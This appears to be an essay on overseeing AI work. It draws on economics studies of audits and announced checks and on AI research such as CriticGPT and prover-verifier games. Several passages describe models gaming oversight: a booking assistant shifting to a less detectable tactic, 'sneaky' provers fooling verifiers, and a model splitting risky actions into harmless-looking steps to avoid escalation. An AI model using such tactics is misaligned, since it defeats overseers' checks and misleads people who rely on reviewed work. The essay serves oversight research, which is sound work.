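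### Checking what seems fine

A rational overseer considers only their own losses when choosing what to check, so an employer can set better priorities by also counting harm to users.

An overseer's priorities can also rest on outdated beliefs about which aspects vary. Overseers can correct for this by reserving some checks for aspects that seem fine and choosing the cases at random.

The reserve can be small. Suppose an engineer believes that 2% of changes have a security flaw and gives 50 randomly chosen changes a full security review. If the belief is right, the reviews will find about one flaw and have only a 0.3% chance of finding five or more. If the rate has risen to 10%, they will find about five and have a 0.5% chance of finding none. The reviews won't catch most flaws, but they will show that security needs attention again.

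Training benefits more if the engineer also records which changes they checked. When the engineer checked security in only one comparison out of ten, the other nine verdicts diluted the reward for secure code. A developer who knew which comparisons included a check could train a separate security score on those alone, where the secure version always won. This works only if the engineer randomly chooses which comparisons to check. If they check security only in payment code, the score may be unreliable for all other code.

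### Planting known defects

Unless the second reviewer is better than the first, a second review won't reveal what the first one missed. Planting defects avoids this problem, because whoever planted them knows what the reviewer should find. Airport screening uses a version called threat image projection. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they caught the fakes.

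Suppose a team plants flaws in 50 code changes and reviewers catch 30. Their miss rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. If they also found 45 real flaws over the same period, there were probably about 75 in total, of which about 30 got through.

Planting defects also keeps them from seeming rare. The engineer from the approve-or-reject example reads nothing when 2% of changes are defective. Adding about 32 defective changes to every 1,000 real ones raises the rate to 5%, and the engineer then catches about 10 of the 20 real defects. For this to work, the engineer must be unable to tell planted defects from real ones, and missing a planted defect must be as bad for them as missing a real one.

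The engineer also wrongly rejects about 104 sound changes. Those rejections cancel out the engineer's gain from catching defects, and the extra reading takes effort, so the engineer would rather the team didn't plant defects. The team should still plant them if real defects harm users much more than they harm the engineer.

The same method can test AI judges. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides datasets of solutions with annotated errors, so researchers can measure how many a judge finds. But Wen and colleagues found when testing their detector that planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones. A team should therefore base its planted flaws on the current model's real failures and update them as the model changes. It should also correct any wrong verdicts on planted flaws before training on them, or the model will be rewarded for the flaws reviewers missed.

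### When to announce the checks

An overseer also has to decide whether to reveal what they will check. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, starts with $G$ police officers on $Z$ miles of road, each covering one mile. Speeding is worth $V$ per mile to a driver, and the fine is $K$. If the officers' locations are secret, drivers speed everywhere when the expected fine is too low:

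$$\frac{KG}{Z} < V.$$

If it is higher than $V$, they don't speed at all. If the police announce their locations and $K$ is higher than $V$, drivers obey the limit on the $G$ patrolled miles and speed on the rest. So secrecy is better when there are many police, and announcing is better when there are few.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose work has 20 aspects. As in the inspection game, suppose the agent gains 1 by cutting a corner but receives a penalty of 5 if the engineer catches it, for a net loss of 4. The engineer can keep the checks secret, announce exactly which aspects they will check, or announce a larger pool and choose from it at random.

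| Aspects the engineer can check | Done properly if checks are secret | Done properly if the engineer announces them exactly | Done properly with the best pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

With three checks, the best pool has 14 aspects. Each aspect then has a just over 20% chance of being checked, which is enough to make cutting corners not worthwhile. Lazear gives a real example of a pool in which the California Highway Patrol announced, on the July 4 weekend of 2004, that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

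Announcing exactly what will be checked works best when most of the work takes a lot of effort compared with the penalty for skipping it. In one of Lazear's examples, an exam has 10 questions about a body of 100 items. If most items are hard to learn, students learn an average of 2.5 items when they know the questions in advance and 0.25 when they don't. If most items are easy, they learn 7.5 when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't.

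*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) gives some field evidence from American schools under the No Child Left Behind law, which punished schools for poor test results. Students did better on skills that had made up more of the state test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers focused on what they expected the test to cover. This fits Lazear's assumption that people respond to predictable checks, but it doesn't show whether students learned more or less overall.

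The right choice also depends on whether the overseer wants to prevent flaws or find them. Lazear points out that a tax authority with few auditors prevents more fraud by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping quiet and fining the people it catches. Similarly, developers can improve a model's behavior on known criteria by training on them, but to evaluate its general habits, they need checks that the training didn't reward.

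### Hiding how much each criterion counts

An overseer can also reveal the criteria but hide their weights. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to a ranking with published weights. Some cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

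In one model, an agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but only the agent knows which. The principal wants a reasonable amount of effort on both. If pay rises linearly with performance and the agent knows how much weight each task gets, no choice of weights gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the agent can choose from a menu of contracts.

Suppose the principal commits to tossing a coin between two pay formulas, each giving more weight to a different task. An agent who dislikes risk will balance their effort to insure against the toss. The principal has to pay more to compensate for the risk, so hiding the weights isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues prove that known weights are better if the agent has no private information, if the agent isn't averse enough to risk, or if the principal doesn't value balance enough. Hidden weights are better when, for example,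 the agent only slightly prefers one task.

This remedy probably won't work on a model trained in the standard way, because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and doesn't penalize risk. Suppose tests count three times as much as security in half of all tasks, the reverse is true in the other half, and the model can't tell which is which. Its average reward is the same as if both always counted equally. A developer who wants balance has to build it into the reward, perhaps by scoring each change on its weaker aspect.

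Secrecy may still help, because keeping a grader's weaknesses out of the training data gives a model less to exploit. In earlier experiments, models changed their behavior after training on documents about their graders.

### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making audits certain. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely come. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each road had cost, and Olken compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent.

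Audits reduced the missing share of road spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the result is clearer when it includes related work such as culverts and retaining walls. The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit, since villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those audited only afterward.

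The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but they didn't look at who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points. These are large increases, given that only 30% of households in the survey had someone working on the project. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced some of the theft with favoritism. Officials may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work, but people with many other social ties, whom officials might also have trusted, weren't clearly more likely to get work. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

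Even without audits, the theft was concentrated where it was hard to check. Villages reported almost exactly the right prices for materials and labor but exaggerated the quantities. Anyone can ask what gravel costs, but measuring how much is in a road requires digging.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because audits rarely led to serious punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing paperwork or skipped procedures, which don't prove theft. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, the missing share fell to an estimated 6%.

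Olken also tried adding more overseers by inviting villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a strong personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. Adding reviewers may similarly do little for an aspect none of them has much reason to check.

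### Penalties for a model in training

A check during training teaches a model nothing unless the result affects its reward, just as an audit with no consequences does little to deter theft. But developers have two advantages over Indonesia's auditors. They can write the checking rate into the training code, so nobody is tempted to stop when the checks keep finding nothing, and they can make the penalty as large as they like. In the example with 20 aspects and three secret checks, raising the penalty from 5 to 7 brings the expected penalty to 7 × 3/20 = 1.05, which is enough to make cutting corners a net loss on every aspect.

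A rare, heavy penalty, though, makes learning noisier and false alarms more damaging. It also punishes only the flaws the overseer catches. When Williams and colleagues added a second overseer, the booking assistant they had trained switched to a less detectable tactic, much as the officials shifted from theft to favoritism. A developer who adds a check should therefore also sample the unchecked behavior most likely to replace what the check prevents.

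Announcing a policy also works differently on a model. The villages changed their behavior before any auditor arrived, but most models respond mainly to rewards they have already received. With these models, an overseer commits to a policy by applying the checks consistently throughout training.

### Help from AI critics

If checking takes less effort, an overseer can check more. An AI critic can reduce the effort by pointing out possible errors. *FindTheFlaws* cites an experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted.

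*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticize code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted than experienced contractors did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. OpenAI adds that other reviewers preferred these joint critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time, though a preferred critique isn't always more accurate.

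Later results have been mixed. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching the web, and some also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

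Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging experiment. Its participants may have done well largely by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy helps less as models' knowledge surpasses that of the people checking them. A critic that identifies a suspicious line of code may be more useful than general advice, because the reviewer can inspect and test that line.

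*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people assess critiques as well as answers. On math questions from China's college entrance exam, a small model's answers were 46% accurate. People were 53% accurate when critiquing answers and 56% accurate when critiquing critiques. Extra layers of criticism don't necessarily take more of a person's time. On an English test with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to critique critiques.

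A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues human supervisors notice. Supervisors can guard against this by writing down their own concerns before opening the critique.

The critic may also have too little information. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI, a large AI conference, in which one model screened AI-written reviews and the organizers read every review it flagged. The screening model didn't see the papers, so it could notice a vague or badly argued review but couldn't check its claims against the paper. Screening this way saves people a lot of reading, but they will miss some convincing mistakes unless they also read a random sample of the unflagged reviews. If developers train on verdicts filtered this way, the mistakes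 the critic misses will keep earning reward.

### Work that is easier to check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. OpenAI found that when a model was trained only to get correct answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its heavily optimized solutions as they did judging less optimized ones.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make a model's solutions to grade-school math problems easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. Over rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful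 prover's solutions.

The method made the model less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. The model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions in a form that is easier to check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. In their own version of the older method, the model was right only 22.3% of the time, though they suggest it might have done better if it had reasoned before writing its solution. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

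Work that is easier to check may also be more persuasive when it is wrong. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The newer method has a related problem, because the second model has to rewrite the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which was 43% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in those cases the rewriting model is also trying to trick the verifier. In theory, an ideal verifier rejects every wrong solution, but human reviewers usually don't get the repeated practice on sneaky solutions that the verifier does.

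Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of solutions are wrong, and clearer writing raises approval of correct solutions from 80% to 95% and of wrong ones from 30% to 45%. Reviewers now give the right verdict 91% of the time, up from 79%. But the share of approved solutions that are wrong has risen from 4% to 5%, so anyone who relies on approved work is slightly worse off. Researchers should report the miss rate separately from average accuracy.

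The objection is weaker when the work comes with evidence that would look different if the work were wrong. If a coding agent supplies a short test that reproduces a bug, the engineer can run it before and after the fix, whereas a well-organized explanation can read just as well whether or not the fix works.

### Less to check

An overseer can also arrange to have less to review. Fewer permission prompts should help with fatigue, but probably won't be enough on their own, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

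Fewer prompts would help more if the remaining ones were riskier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a classifier escalates 50 commands, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Each prompt then has a 16% chance of being dangerous instead of 1%, which makes it more worth reading. The other two dangerous commands never reach a person, so someone should also check a random sample of the commands the classifier allows.

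Training can undermine this arrangement if escalation lowers a model's reward, for instance by delaying its task. The model might then learn to split a risky action into steps that each look harmless. If asking for approval never lowers the reward, the model may ask too often, as Cursor's Composer did with clarifying questions.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to limit its reviewers' work in other ways. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 conference, each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which should discourage people from submitting unfinished work.

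Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. An author who understands the paper can probably record this in a few hours, but one who doesn't has to learn the material first. The video therefore moves some of the effort from reviewers to authors. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That saves reviewers time, but it could penalize good research by poor speakers, and a good talk doesn't show that a proof is correct.

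Submissions have risen despite the rules. The previous two conferences each received about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC lists 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules, but a limit of five doesn't prevent growth from many people submitting one or two papers each. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they were new to the field's major conferences. Its submissions still tripled to 60,000, according to STOC's committee.

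A software team could similarly limit how many changes each person or AI agent has waiting for review. It would also need to limit the size of each change, or an agent could fit more into each one and make it harder to check. Requiring the agent to explain its work wouldn't screen out bad changes the way STOC's video might, because a language model can easily write a fluent explanation of almost anything. The team could instead ask the person who submits the agent's code to explain it.
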